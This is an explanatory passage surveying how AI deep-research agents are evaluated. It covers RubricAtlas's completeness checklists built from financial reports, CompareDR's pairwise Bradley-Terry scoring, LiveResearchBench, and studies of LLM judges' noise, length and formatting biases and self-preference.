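*Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) instead uses the full text of 100 Wikipedia "Good Articles" as its standard. These have passed a review by Wikipedia's editors, so people have decided what belongs in each one. Huang and colleagues note that Perplexity's agent covered more of these articles than OpenAI's o3 agent did (29.21 against 25.12), whereas o3 has the higher coverage in DRBench Pro. The studies may have tested different versions of the agents, but the choice of standard could also explain the reversal.

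Even a perfect tree would measure only whether a report contains certain facts. The roguelike question is about how technical limits, cultural influences and design choices interacted to shape the genre, but its criteria are facts the report should mention, such as that Ken Arnold wrote a software library for drawing text on a screen. A report could state this without explaining why it mattered. *RubricAtlas* and *CompareDR* deal with the quality of such explanations.

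The judge marks each criterion separately, so a report doesn't have to connect the facts in a chain. Huang and colleagues checked a sample of 500 reports and found that when a report met two consecutive criteria, the supporting sentences were in the same section 87% of the time. Most reports therefore probably discuss linked facts together, but two facts can share a section without any explanation of how one leads to the other.

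## RubricAtlas: deriving the expected analysis from many expert reports

An investor who asks for a valuation of a company expects the report to analyze certain questions, such as what drives the company's sales and how much the valuation depends on the forecasts. These questions are largely the same for a bus maker and a brewery, even though the answers differ. *RubricAtlas* collects these recurring questions from expert reports and uses them to measure *completeness*, or how fully an agent's report carries out the expected analyses.

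DeepResearch Bench II takes the criteria for each task, including the answers, from one expert article on the subject. *RubricAtlas* uses expert reports that are mostly about other companies or markets of the same type as the one in the task, so it can take the questions from them but not the answers.

### From 3,079 reports to a list of questions

RubricAtlas starts with 3,079 Chinese financial research reports in 99 types. Each type combines one of 13 kinds of research question with one of 31 industries, and contains between 10 and 60 reports. RubricAtlas extracts the analytical questions that each report addresses, then merges questions that differ only in their subject. At least three reports must support a merged question, and language models check that it applies to other subjects and fits the request. This leaves about nine questions per type.

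Each question has about nine yes-or-no checkpoints, which state what an adequate answer contains. Part of an imagined type, the valuation of companies that make buses, might look like this:

| Analytical question | Reports that address it | Two of its checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| What drives sales? | 27 of 30 | Separates the number of buses sold from the price per bus; identifies the main buyers |
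| How profitable is the company compared with its rivals? | 18 of 30 | Names at least two rivals; uses the same measure of profit for all of them |
| How much does the valuation depend on its assumptions? | 8 of 30 | Changes at least one assumption; gives the resulting value |
| What happens if public subsidies end? | 5 of 30 | Estimates how many sales depend on subsidies; estimates the effect on profit |

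The first two are *consensus* questions, which most reports of the type address. The other two are *differentiating* questions, which fewer reports address.

To mark an agent's report, an LLM judge first finds the passages that deal with each question. It then decides whether the report passes each checkpoint. It must cite the passages that justify a "yes" and must not fill gaps from its own knowledge. A question's score is essentially the share of its checkpoints that the report passes, and completeness is a weighted average over the questions. The published scores imply that differentiating questions carry about 60% of the weight.

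To test whether the score responds to missing analysis, the team deleted every passage that answered one question. The average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21, while scores for questions that shared no text with it hardly changed.

The merging is less reliable. Delin Wang, the first author and a graduate student in finance, checked 297 links between original questions and their merged versions. Wang judged 78% faithful, 15% partly faithful and 7% wrong.

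There are other ways to write a checklist for financial reports. *FinDeepResearch* (2025) starts from a template of 6 sections, 18 subsections and 247 grading items that the team developed with senior financial experts. In *FinResearchBench II*, Luan, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead had language models draft 14,450 criteria from ten AI agents' reports on 104 user requests. They kept the 2,600 criteria on which three judges always agreed and which at least one agent met and another failed. This method needs no experts to write or apply the criteria, but if all ten agents leave out an important analysis, the criteria are unlikely to cover it.

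### One expert report covers about half of the questions

With a full list for each type, the team could measure how much of it a single expert report covers. In the bus example, the 30 reports answer 58 of a possible 120 questions, so the average report covers 48%. In the real data, the median across types was 54%, and individual types ranged from 14% to 83%. Coverage was higher for reports on companies (73%) than for retrospective reviews (33%).

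Brevity explains only part of this, since the longest third of reports still covered only 63%, compared with 50% for the shortest third. The measure is also slightly circular because each report helped to create the list the team measured it against, but removing a report's own contribution lowered the median only to 53%.

The team then tested whether the choice of expert report affects the ranking of agents. It chose one expert report per type at random, dropped every question that this report did not address, and recalculated the agents' scores. It repeated this 200 times, then did the same with three and ten expert reports per type. The agents' reports and the judge's decisions stayed the same, so only the choice of questions could change the result. As a control, the team selected the same number of questions at random.

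| Expert reports per type | Questions covered | Kendall's tau with the full ranking | Tau for random questions | Leader changes | Leader changes for random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 0.69 | 0.78 | 24% | 7% |
| 3 | 79% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 96% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0% | 0% |

Ten agents form 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.69 means that about seven pairs swapped places. With random questions, about five did. Much of the instability therefore comes from having half as many questions. But relying on one expert per type adds to the instability, and it changed the overall leader more than three times as often as choosing questions at random.

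In the bus example, suppose agent X scores 80% on the first two questions and 20% on the last two, while agent Y scores 60% on all four. If every question counts equally, Y leads 60% to 50%. But X leads 80% to 60% if the agents are graded against an expert report that addresses only the first two questions.

A benchmark often takes a task and its criteria from the same article. To imitate this, the team kept only the questions in the report it had used to construct each task. Average completeness rose by 10.5 points, and tau fell to 0.60, compared with 0.81 for the same number of random questions. Completeness rose partly because these reports contain more consensus questions, on which agents do better. Random selections with the same mix of questions raised scores by 5.6 points. The remaining 4.9 points may reflect the wording of the task, which could steer agents towards whatever the source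 report emphasised.

Rankings on individual tasks changed even more. The best agent changed on 50% of the tasks, but it also changed on 45% with randomly chosen questions, so having fewer questions matters much more here than which expert wrote the report.

### What this means for benchmarks with one expert text

DeepResearch Bench II is the clearest case. If its source articles are as selective as the financial reports, an agent can lose points for omitting an analysis that only one expert chose to include, but lose none for omitting one that most experts would expect. Choosing different source articles could also easily reverse a lead of a few points. The evidence applies most directly to the benchmark's analysis criteria, because *RubricAtlas* did not test lists of facts. RACE is less exposed to this problem because its criteria don't come from the reference report.

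Researchers who evaluate summaries have met the same problem. For *Examining the consensus between human summaries* (2003), van Halteren and Teufel collected 50 summaries of one news report about the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. Only three facts appeared in all 50, and together they say "Fortuyn was murdered". When they ranked summaries by similarity to a single reference, the rankings from two randomly chosen references had an average correlation of only 0.20.

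A year later, Nenkova and Passonneau, in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, weighted each fact by the number of human summaries that contained it. They compared rankings based on a few reference summaries with a ranking based on nine. The average Spearman's rho was 0.41 with one reference and 0.87 with four. These correlations are lower than those for the agents partly because they are for individual summaries, while the agents' scores are averaged over 98 tasks. *References Matter* (2025) found that automatic scores for summaries tend to agree better with human judgment when there are more references.

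A benchmark's makers could remedy this by using several experts, but they will rarely find ten expert articles on the same question about small cities that are losing workers. Pooling reports on different subjects avoids this difficulty, but only for questions that recur. The figure of ten is also specific to this collection, because it is the number of reports needed to reproduce the collection's own list and ranking.

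An analyst may skip the question about subsidies because the company receives none. RubricAtlas does not separate such sensible omissions from oversights, so 54% coverage does not mean that the average analyst did only about half of the necessary work.

### Where ten agents fall short

Each agent wrote one report per type, and two LLM judges marked the reports separately. One type dropped out, leaving 98 tasks for the comparison.

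| Agent | Completeness (DeepSeek judge) | Consensus questions (DeepSeek judge) | Differentiating questions (DeepSeek judge) | Completeness (GPT judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 | 67.1 | 54.2 | 50.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 57.5 | 67.4 | 51.1 | 49.6 |
| Mimo V2.6 Pro | 57.0 | 65.8 | 51.1 | 48.1 |
| Mimo V2.6 Flash | 57.0 | 65.5 | 51.8 | 48.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.5 | 66.1 | 50.4 | 47.5 |
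| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 56.0 | 64.6 | 49.9 | 47.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 55.5 | 67.3 | 47.8 | 47.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5 | 61.0 | 43.0 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49.9 | 59.4 | 43.1 | 43.6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 49.4 | 60.9 | 41.7 | 42.2 |

All ten agents scored 13 to 20 points lower on differentiating questions than on consensus questions. Separating the two groups helps show where agents differ. Doubao's agent matched Claude's on consensus questions but scored six points lower on differentiating ones, so it does the standard analyses well and omits the less common ones more often than Claude's does. Most expert reports also skip differentiating questions, so the low scores don't show that agents do worse than analysts.

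Claude's lead over GLM is uncertain under both judges, and the agents in third to seventh place are within 1.5 points of each other. The bottom three are clearly behind. Each agent ran only once per task, so the margins of error don't include run-to-run variance.

Claude's agent averaged 53 searches and 50 page reads per report, while Gemini's averaged 13 and 5. But within a task, the correlation between how much an agent browsed and how complete its report was reached at most 0.26.

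Length was more strongly associated with the score. A report twice as long as another scored about 6 points higher under the DeepSeek judge and 4 points higher under the GPT judge. The team tested padding by adding irrelevant or repeated text and found no gain, but the test was too small to rule out a gain of up to about 3 points. It also didn't cover on-topic text that adds nothing, which is the padding an agent is most likely to produce.

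Copying seems to be a minor problem. The title of the expert report behind a task appeared in the search results or pages of only 5% of runs, and those runs scored no higher than others.

### Two judges, and one human check

The two judges, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, made the same decision on 85.4% of 81,469 checkpoints (Cohen's kappa 0.71). GPT-6 Luna was stricter, passing 48% of checkpoints compared with DeepSeek's 56%, and its completeness scores were 8 points lower on average. The two judges still ranked the agents similarly (Kendall's tau 0.87). Of the 36 pairs of agents that were more than one point apart under DeepSeek, only one changed order under GPT-6 Luna. The choice of judge therefore affects the scores much more than the order of clearly separated agents.

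DeepSeek's model was also one of the ten agents. After adjusting for report length, the team found no sign that the DeepSeek judge favoured that agent, but could not rule out an advantage of up to two points.

Agreement between two models does not show that either is right. Wang marked 300 checkpoints without seeing the models' decisions, and agreed with DeepSeek on 74.3% and with GPT-6 Luna on 71.7%. The sample deliberately included many checkpoints on which the models disagreed, and adjusting for this raises the figures to about 81% and 78%. Wang, a student who had helped to design the method, was the only human marker, so a test with independent analysts would be much more convincing.

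The judges agreed far less about whether the arguments were sound. They looked for ten kinds of flaw, including missing steps in the reasoning and overstated causes. The median kappa was 0.16, and the highest was 0.29. When the judges checked whether sources were qualified to support a claim, DeepSeek found a problem in 341 answers and GPT-6 Luna in 25, but only 8 answers were flagged by both. One likely reason is that each judge has to decide what counts as "overstated".

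The team therefore left these flaws out of the completeness score, so a report could pass both checkpoints about rivals by comparing the bus maker with two companies that mainly sell lorries.

### Common questions are not always the important ones

*RubricAtlas* measures what analysts usually do, and acknowledges that a frequent question need not be an important one. Other research on financial reports suggests that how often a topic appears can differ greatly from how much it matters. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (Lv, 2025) used 1.2 million analyst reports to predict share returns and built a trading strategy from the predictions. Discussion of a company's strategic outlook made up 15% of the text but contributed 41% of the strategy's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk. Financial analysis, the largest category, contributed about 16%.

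*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) reports a similar problem with machine-written criteria for checking companies and contracts before a deal. The full pool of criteria covered 87.6% of what senior experts had asked for. Selecting the 60 criteria that most resembled others in the pool reduced coverage to 34.9%, and near-duplicates took up some of the 60 places. A well-chosen 60 could have kept the full 87.6%. This evidence is indirect, because it concerns repetition in a model's suggestions, and it comes from only four tasks.

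A more complete report may not lead to better judgment either. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) studied US analysts before and after FactSet, a financial data company, added generative AI to its platform. Compared with other reports, those that cited FactSet afterwards covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods, but their earnings forecasts became less accurate on average. The decline was concentrated among analysts with heavy workloads. The study could not observe who used the AI, but it shows that forecasts can become less accurate even as the analysis becomes broader.

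*RubricAtlas* includes only a small test of whether completeness scores match a reader's preferences. Wang compared 20 pairs of reports and had a preference in 13 of them. The preferred report had the higher completeness score in eight of those 13 pairs, which is little better than chance.

The weighting somewhat reduces the influence of convention because the less common questions count for more. Claude's agent still ranked first under five other weightings that kept both groups of questions, but GLM's ranked first when only consensus questions counted.

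Like other checklists, this one gives no credit for an analysis it doesn't list, and the three-report minimum keeps the most original questions out.

All the source reports are also in Chinese and about finance. Conventions in other countries may differ, and many professions have no large supply of reports that address the same questions about different subjects. The team suggests legal documents and literature surveys as possible next steps. The council's bus question would be harder to cover unless enough other cities had published studies of their fleets.

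## CompareDR: judging analytical depth by setting two reports side by side

The two judges in *RubricAtlas* mostly agreed on whether a report carried out an analysis, but rarely on whether its arguments were sound. In CompareDR, Wu and colleagues instead use a judge that marks reports one at a time only for requirements that a checklist can settle. It judges the quality of the reasoning by comparing two reports and choosing the better one.

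### Why reasoning may be easier to compare than to mark

In the first section's example of Japan's elderly consumer market, the report with the demand scenarios concludes that total demand could hold steady until 2050 if higher spending per person makes up for a smaller elderly population. It also shows how much this forecast depends on assumptions about income. The other report looks for opportunities in separate customer groups. A judge scoring the reasoning out of five might reasonably give both reports a 4. If the judge is instead asked which report contributes more to the market assessment, it has to weigh the forecast and its uncertainty against the detail about customers.

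*ReportLogic* points out that there is no universal standard for sound logic, because the question determines how much evidence an argument needs and which steps it must spell out. Comparing two reports requires no such standard. *Comparative Separation* (2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who argued in the 1920s that people are more consistent when they compare things than when they rate them. This advantage may not hold everywhere. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), recalibrating the absolute scores eliminated it.

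People also need guidance on what to compare. When experts in *ReportLogic* chose the more logical of two reports without guidance, their agreement was only 0.37, measured by a version of kappa for several raters. It rose to 0.67 with general definitions of eight aspects of logic, and to 0.71 with instructions tailored to each pair. Part of the last increase may have occurred simply because the tailored instructions, which a language model wrote, directed all the experts to the same passages.

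### What the judge marks and what it compares

CompareDR has 40 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, from DeepResearch Bench, DeepResearch Bench II and ResearchRubrics. Nine agents each wrote one report per task, which gives 360 reports and 1,440 pairs. Language models drafted the criteria, mostly from the three source benchmarks' own criteria, and three people reviewed the drafts.

| Quality | Criteria for marking one report | Guidelines for comparing two |
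|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (meeting the task's requirements) | 669 | 0 |
| Evidence | 106 | 38 |
| Reasoning | 0 | 98 |
| Synthesis | 0 | 67 |
| Readability | 1 | 120 |
| Total | 776 | 323 |

For the Japanese market, a judge using a pointwise criterion might check whether a spending estimate states its assumptions. The judge gives a mark from 1 to 5, using a description of each mark. With a pairwise guideline, the judge might compare whether the scenarios or the customer groups are more valuable for the task. The judge then chooses one of five verdicts, from "clearly worse" to "clearly better".

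Long reports are hard to compare this way, so a model first maps each report's argument. The map lists the claims, their conditions and the links between them, and each entry points to a passage in the text. A map of Report B from the first section would link the cabin heater to the lost range, then to the eleven long routes and the chargers at the terminus. For each guideline, the model uses the maps to find the relevant passages in both reports and describes up to three important differences. The judge reads these descriptions alongside the full reports and gives its verdict, then repeats the comparison with the reports in the opposite order. To judge readability, it compares the original texts without the maps.

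The judge can also trigger a fact check when a doubtful claim could change its verdict. A second model opens the pages the report cites for that claim and, if necessary, searches for others. In a task on removing alcohol from wine, Gemini's report described one technology but cited a study of another. After the check, the judge lowered the report's mark for evidence from 4 to 3 and changed the rival report's advantage from slight to clear.

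### How preferences become scores

The simplest way to turn comparisons into scores is to count wins, but a win over a strong opponent should count for more than a win over a weak one. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952, allows for this by giving each competitor a strength. If *s* is the strength of one report and *t* that of another, then

probability that the first report wins = *s* / (*s* + *t*)

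Suppose reports X, Y and Z have strengths of 4, 2 and 1. X should beat Y in 67% of comparisons and Z in 80%, and Y should beat Z in 67%. In practice only the results are known, so a program looks for the strengths that fit them best. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) notes that this works even when many pairs are never compared, because the program estimates all the strengths together.

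Wu and colleagues use an extended version that predicts the probability of each of the five verdicts, which are worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. For example, if the predicted probabilities for a report against one opponent are 5% clearly worse, 10% slightly worse, 15% equal, 40% slightly better and 30% clearly better, its expected score against that opponent is 0 + 2.5 + 7.5 + 30 + 30 = 70. The report's pairwise score is the average of its expected scores against all opponents on the same task.

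When a quality has both a pointwise and a pairwise score, each counts for half of that quality's score. Responsiveness and evidence each make up 30% of the total, and readability makes up 20%. Reasoning and synthesis, the two qualities closest to analytical depth, make up only 10% each.

### Results for nine agents

| Agent | Total | Reasoning | Synthesis | Evidence | Responsiveness | Readability |
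|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-6) | 83.08 | 74.83 | 73.74 | 86.09 | 93.07 | 72.35 |
| LongCat | 82.62 | 82.64 | 78.79 | 83.60 | 93.59 | 66.61 |
| Kimi (K3) | 78.86 | 70.19 | 67.04 | 76.55 | 90.88 | 74.52 |
| Claude (Opus 5) | 66.93 | 52.03 | 57.61 | 69.58 | 86.74 | 45.33 |
| MiniMax (M3) | 64.46 | 47.33 | 46.19 | 60.85 | 84.41 | 57.63 |
| GPT Researcher (GPT-5.5) | 58.96 | 36.35 | 46.75 | 59.11 | 78.86 | 46.30 |
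| DuMate | 56.06 | 35.08 | 37.93 | 50.24 | 82.92 | 44.05 |
| Gemini (3.7 Flash) | 51.22 | 35.51 | 27.73 | 46.11 | 81.25 | 33.42 |
| Qwen (3.8 Max) | 38.45 | 16.05 | 14.22 | 39.60 | 70.18 | 12.44 |

ChatGPT's agent came first by less than half a point. LongCat's agent beat it by 7.8 points on reasoning, but this lead added only 0.8 points to LongCat's total.

The columns use different scales. Responsiveness is based entirely on marks, so all nine agents could score 90. The reasoning scores come only from comparisons and must average 50, because one report's gain is the other's loss. LongCat's 82.64 therefore shows that its reasoning usually beat the other agents', but not whether it was good. If all nine agents improved by the same amount, their reasoning scores would not change. Comparisons also magnify small, consistent differences, since an agent whose reasoning was always slightly worse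 than its rivals' would score 25.

### Agreement with one reader

To test the judge, a member of the project team compared 80 pairs of reports without knowing which agents had written them. Wu and colleagues then compared these preferences with the verdicts of CompareDR and three other methods.

| Method | Matches out of 80 | Agreement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompareDR | 69 | 86.25% | 77.50–93.75% |
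| GPT-5.5 reads both reports and chooses | 67 | 83.75% | 76.25–91.25% |
| OpenRS (a model writes new criteria for each pair) | 63 | 78.75% | 68.75–87.50% |
| Scoring methods of the source benchmarks | 51 | 63.75% | 52.50–73.75% |

CompareDR's kappa was 0.746. It clearly did better than the source benchmarks' own methods, but it beat a plain comparison by GPT-5.5 by two pairs, which could easily be chance. Its additional steps take a lot of computation. The main evaluation used at least 688 million tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), or about 1.9 million per report. Removing the fact-check findings left the number of matches at 69. Replacing the maps with summaries, while also leaving those findings out of the content comparisons, reduced it to 67.

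CompareDR didn't recognise any of the seven ties the reader found. Where the reader preferred one report, CompareDR chose the same one in 69 of 73 cases. This suggests that it can usually identify the better report but can't be relied on to recognise when two are equally good.

Overall preference is also a weak test of whether the judge can assess reasoning, because Wu and colleagues matched 62 of the 80 preferences using only the pointwise criteria, which don't cover reasoning or synthesis. The reader's verdicts on each quality are more informative. The judge agreed with them most often on reasoning (78.75%), followed by synthesis (72.5%), and least often on evidence (58.75%). The result for reasoning supports the idea that it can be compared reliably.

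All of this depends on the judgments of one person, who belonged to the team. Another reader might have agreed with CompareDR less often. Hwang and colleagues had two experts judge each pair of scientific reports, and the two gave the same verdict only 55% of the time, partly because a tie from one and a preference from the other counted as disagreement. Some experts cared most about relevance, others about citations. Hwang and colleagues also found that agreement rises when the systems differ more in quality, and CompareDR's agents differ widely, scoring from 38 to 83 points.

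### What happens when someone alters a report

A more direct test is to change a report in a known way and see whether its score moves in the right direction. *Super Research* (2026) does this by adding facts to 120 reports and removing facts from them. Wu and colleagues mostly left the facts and topics alone and changed the analysis, qualifications, synthesis or presentation. For instance, an edit to a report on the council's buses might shorten "electric buses are cheaper if diesel prices stay high" to "electric buses are cheaper".

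The team chose one report per task and planned a better, a worse and an equally good version of it. Three people reviewed the plans, an AI system called Codex Astra rewrote the reports, and people then confirmed that each of the 120 versions had changed as intended. An evaluator passes if it scores the better version above the original, the worse version below it and the equal version about the same. The table covers the 119 versions that every method scored.

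| Method | Better versions recognised | Worse versions recognised | Equal versions recognised | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompareDR | 32 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 26 of 39 | 64.2% |
| The same criteria, all marked pointwise | 6 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 29 of 39 | 37.8% |
| RACE | 12 of 40 | 20 of 40 | 17 of 39 | 40.8% |
| Scoring methods of the source benchmarks | 21 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 6 of 39 | 34.1% |

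With three possible answers, guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 33%, so the methods that mark reports separately did little better than chance. CompareDR did much better, but it still failed to recognise 21 of the 40 worse versions as worse. This may be because the judge favours the rewriter's prose, which would make it more likely to recognise improvements and to miss damage.

The macro-F1 figures are somewhat optimistic. Each method needs a threshold for deciding when two scores are "about the same", and Wu and colleagues chose the thresholds that worked best on the same reports used to calculate the figures.

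They also checked whether the judge noticed the change in the particular quality that the edit targeted.

| Quality targeted | CompareDR correct | Pointwise marking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 21 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Reasoning | 32 of 56 | 27 of 56 |
| Synthesis | 8 of 22 | 7 of 22 |
| Evidence | 8 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Responsiveness | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

CompareDR got 20 more of these judgments right than pointwise marking did, and 15 of the 20 were about readability. For reasoning, it got only five more right out of 56, and for synthesis both methods were close to guessing. Comparing reports therefore helped far more with judging presentation than with judging analytical depth, where it had seemed most promising.

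In an earlier test with cruder flaws, Ben Avraham and colleagues produced a sound report and a flawed one for each of ten questions. The flawed reports contained circular arguments and unsupported claims but were just as fluent. Their RACE scores were only about 9% lower on average, and several scored higher than the sound versions. Their scores for reasoning quality in DREAM, where an agent checks the argument against outside sources, were about 40% lower. The contrast is smaller than it looks because RACE's formula compresses differences. A 9% fall, from 50 to 45.5, means that a report's marks dropped by about 17% relative to the reference.

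### LiveResearchBench: a different method for each quality

Before CompareDR, *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) also used comparison for only some qualities. It tested 17 agents on 100 tasks and chose a separate method for each of six qualities.

| Quality | Method | Reported agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Checklist of ten items | 98.3% |
| Coverage | Checklist written for each task | 100% |
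| Consistency within the report | Count of contradictions | 82.0% |
| Presence of citations | Count of claims without a proper citation | 85.9% |
| Accuracy of citations | Check of each cited page | 87.1% |
| Analysis depth | Comparison with a baseline report | 92.5% |

The team first asked the judge for a single rating from 0 to 10, but these ratings agreed with people's less than 60% of the time on every quality. When the judge's overall assessment was favorable, it rarely checked for specific faults. Having it count errors forces it to check, but counting errors doesn't measure depth, so for depth the team chose to have the judge compare two reports.

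CompareDR compares each report with one by Open Deep Research, an open-source agent running on GPT-5. Two judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score both reports out of five on each of five criteria: detailed causal reasoning, trade-offs and implications, criticism of assumptions, use of evidence, and insight relative to length. They score each pair in both orders. A difference of one point or less out of 25 is a tie, and an agent's result is the share of the remaining comparisons that it wins.

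The 92.5% agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. It comes from 40 comparisons on which three candidate judges had disagreed. An expert first gave an independent verdict, then read the judges' explanations and chose the judge they preferred. In 92.5% of cases the choice included GPT-5 or Gemini. In the rest, the expert chose only Claude 4 Sonnet or none of the three. On 40 other comparisons, where all three judges agreed, people agreed with them 95% of the time.

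Depth needs its own measure because high coverage doesn't guarantee it. Grok-4 Heavy had the highest coverage score, 89.3, but was barely better than the baseline on depth. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the agents are "deep searchers" that collect information without analysing it much.

Comparing agents with a fixed baseline costs less, because a new agent needs only one comparison per task and its result doesn't change when other agents join. However, a fixed baseline can't reliably rank two agents that both beat it almost every time. CompareDR's comparisons between all nine agents avoid this problem but cost more. Wu and colleagues found that having a new agent face two opponents per task instead of six cut the estimated cost of adding it by 64% and changed its total by only 0.3 points on average.

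### Opponents and style

CompareDR's scores also depend on which other agents are compared. Wu and colleagues ran most of their checks, including the one with the human reader, on an earlier set of reports from seven agents. Five of those agents have exactly the same responsiveness scores in the nine-agent comparison, so their reports were almost certainly the same. But their readability scores were 4 to 8 points lower in the nine-agent comparison because their opponents had changed. Claude's, for example, fell from 53.60 to 45.33.

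One of those opponents was LongCat's agent, which Wu and several colleagues helped to build. Its readability score rose from 32.99 to 66.61 between the two sets, and its total rose from 68.77 to 82.62. Its responsiveness score, which doesn't depend on opponents, also rose, so the nine-agent comparison evidently uses different LongCat reports. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes extra editing that improved the agent's readability in automatic comparisons, which may explain part of the change. The human reader didn't judge the reports that put LongCat in second place.

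The choice of judge also affects the results. On 20 tasks with four agents, DeepSeek's model ranked the agents in the same order as GPT-5.5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro put LongCat's agent above both OpenAI's and Claude's. Swapping the order of the two reports reversed Gemini's preference in 15% of cases, compared with 6% for GPT-5.5. In a smaller trial, every time the swap reversed Gemini's verdict on readability, Gemini had chosen whichever report came first in both orders.

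A reader or judge who prefers one report may just like how it is written. In *ReportLogic*, length was the superficial feature that swayed LLM judges most consistently. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) required its 16 annotators to read both reports in full before choosing, because people often decide after the first few paragraphs. CompareDR's maps and separate guidelines should make style less likely to influence the verdict on reasoning. But its judge detected 84% of the changes in readability and only 57% of those in reasoning, so a well-written report with a weak argument could still win.

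## Testing the judges: can a language model tell the better report?

Language models gave almost all the scores in the benchmarks so far, and most of the makers checked their judge on a small sample of their own reports. Several studies from 2026 test the judges themselves.

### Noise, bias and blindness

Judge noise is the variation in a judge's marks for an unchanged report. A judge can also show *bias*, a consistent preference for, say, long reports or reports by its own model family. *Blindness* is the failure to detect a fault, such as an invented figure that the judge has no way to recognise as invented.

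Suppose the council's bus report deserves 60 points, but the judge adds 5 because the report is long and fails to take off 10 for a wrong calculation of the number of chargers. Noise also moves each mark up or down by about 3 points, so one marking might give 72 and the next 77. Averaging nine markings partly cancels out the noise and will usually give a score within a point or so of 75, which is stable but still about 15 points too high.

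Luan and colleagues measured noise in their test of financial reports by repeating the marking of 6,625 criteria three times. The verdicts differed at least once on 9% of the criteria. This share was highest for criteria about insight (10%) and lowest for criteria about following instructions (7%).

A majority vote should settle such cases if the judge is usually right. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a paper on a software toolkit for marking against rubrics, reports a test of this on 80 chatbot answers labelled in advance. Gemini 3 Flash was 60.4% accurate with a single vote, and taking three or five votes from it added at most 1.1 points. The same change lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4 nano by 2 to 4 points. Llama 3.1 8B gained 2 to 5 points, but its kappa stayed near zero. A vote among the three models reached 57.1%, worse than Gemini alone, because two weak judges can outvote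 a better one. Each set-up ran only once, so the smaller differences may be chance.

Researchers can counter a judge's bias toward a report's position or length by swapping the order of the two reports or matching their lengths. A judge that cannot detect a fault needs more information, such as a rubric that contains the answer.

### Longer, or more complete?

Longer reports often cover more, so a judge that prefers them may have a good reason. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used two sets of short answers to test whether judges favor length itself or completeness. For the first set, a model expanded 50 answers from an average of 64 words to 178, with instructions to add no new facts. For the second, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so the longer versions were more complete. A judge that chooses by length alone would pick the longer version in both sets,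 while one that chooses by completeness would pick it only in the second.

| Judge | Lean towards the longer answer when the extra text is padding | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

A judge's lean is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. All five models favoured more complete answers, and three also favoured padded ones. When Soumik gave the judges more careful instructions, asking them to reason step by step against a rubric, and showed them each pair in both orders, GPT-4o's lean rose to +0.28 and Claude's to +0.14.

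The experiment did not fully follow its design, because 16 of the 50 "expanded" answers came out shorter than the originals. Soumik counted by actual length, so the original counted as the longer answer in those pairs. The answers were also far shorter than research reports, and the models date from 2024 and 2025.

Formatting had a larger effect than length. When judges compared a version with headings and lists to a plain prose version of the same content, four of them leaned towards the formatted version by 0.40 to 0.76, and GPT-4o by 0.10. Two people who judged 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This effect may matter less for deep research reports, because nearly every agent uses headings and tables.

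### Does a judge favour its own family?

Self-preference is harder to measure because a model's reports may really be better than its rivals'. For example, the high marks GPT-4.1 gave its own reports on DeepResearch Bench could be more accurate than the lower marks Gemini gave them.

Luan and colleagues tested whether judges favor agents from their own model family. They removed each judge in turn from a panel of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, then reselected the criteria and reranked the ten agents. Without the Gemini judge, Gemini's agent stayed in third place. Without the GPT judge, ChatGPT's agent fell one place, but it had led Qwen's by only 0.04 points. Self-preference therefore does not seem to have shaped that ranking. However, yes-or-no criteria limit the influence of a judge's preferences, so a judge that compares whole reports might behave differently. Soumik had judges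 compare whole answers, using 50 pairs by Gemini and Claude, and found that they did not consistently prefer answers from their own family.

### Ranking reports of the same length

In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tried to keep length from affecting the comparison. They grouped reports on questions from DeepResearch Bench and ResearcherBench, which covers AI research, into 331 sets: 160 pairs, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four. The reports in each set answer the same question, have fairly similar scores and differ in length by at most 10%, not counting web addresses.

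Nineteen judges had to pick the best report in each set and rank the reports in the larger sets. Some were general language models, and others were reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Better of two | Best of three | Three in order | Best of four | Four in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9% | 60.1% | 47.1% | 57.6% | 33.3% |
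| Kimi K2 | 87.5% | 79.7% | 61.6% | 66.7% | 39.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9% | 91.3% | 70.3% | 81.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 81.3% | 84.8% | 66.7% | 78.8% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B reward model | 66.3% | 69.6% | 53.6% | 72.7% | 48.5% |
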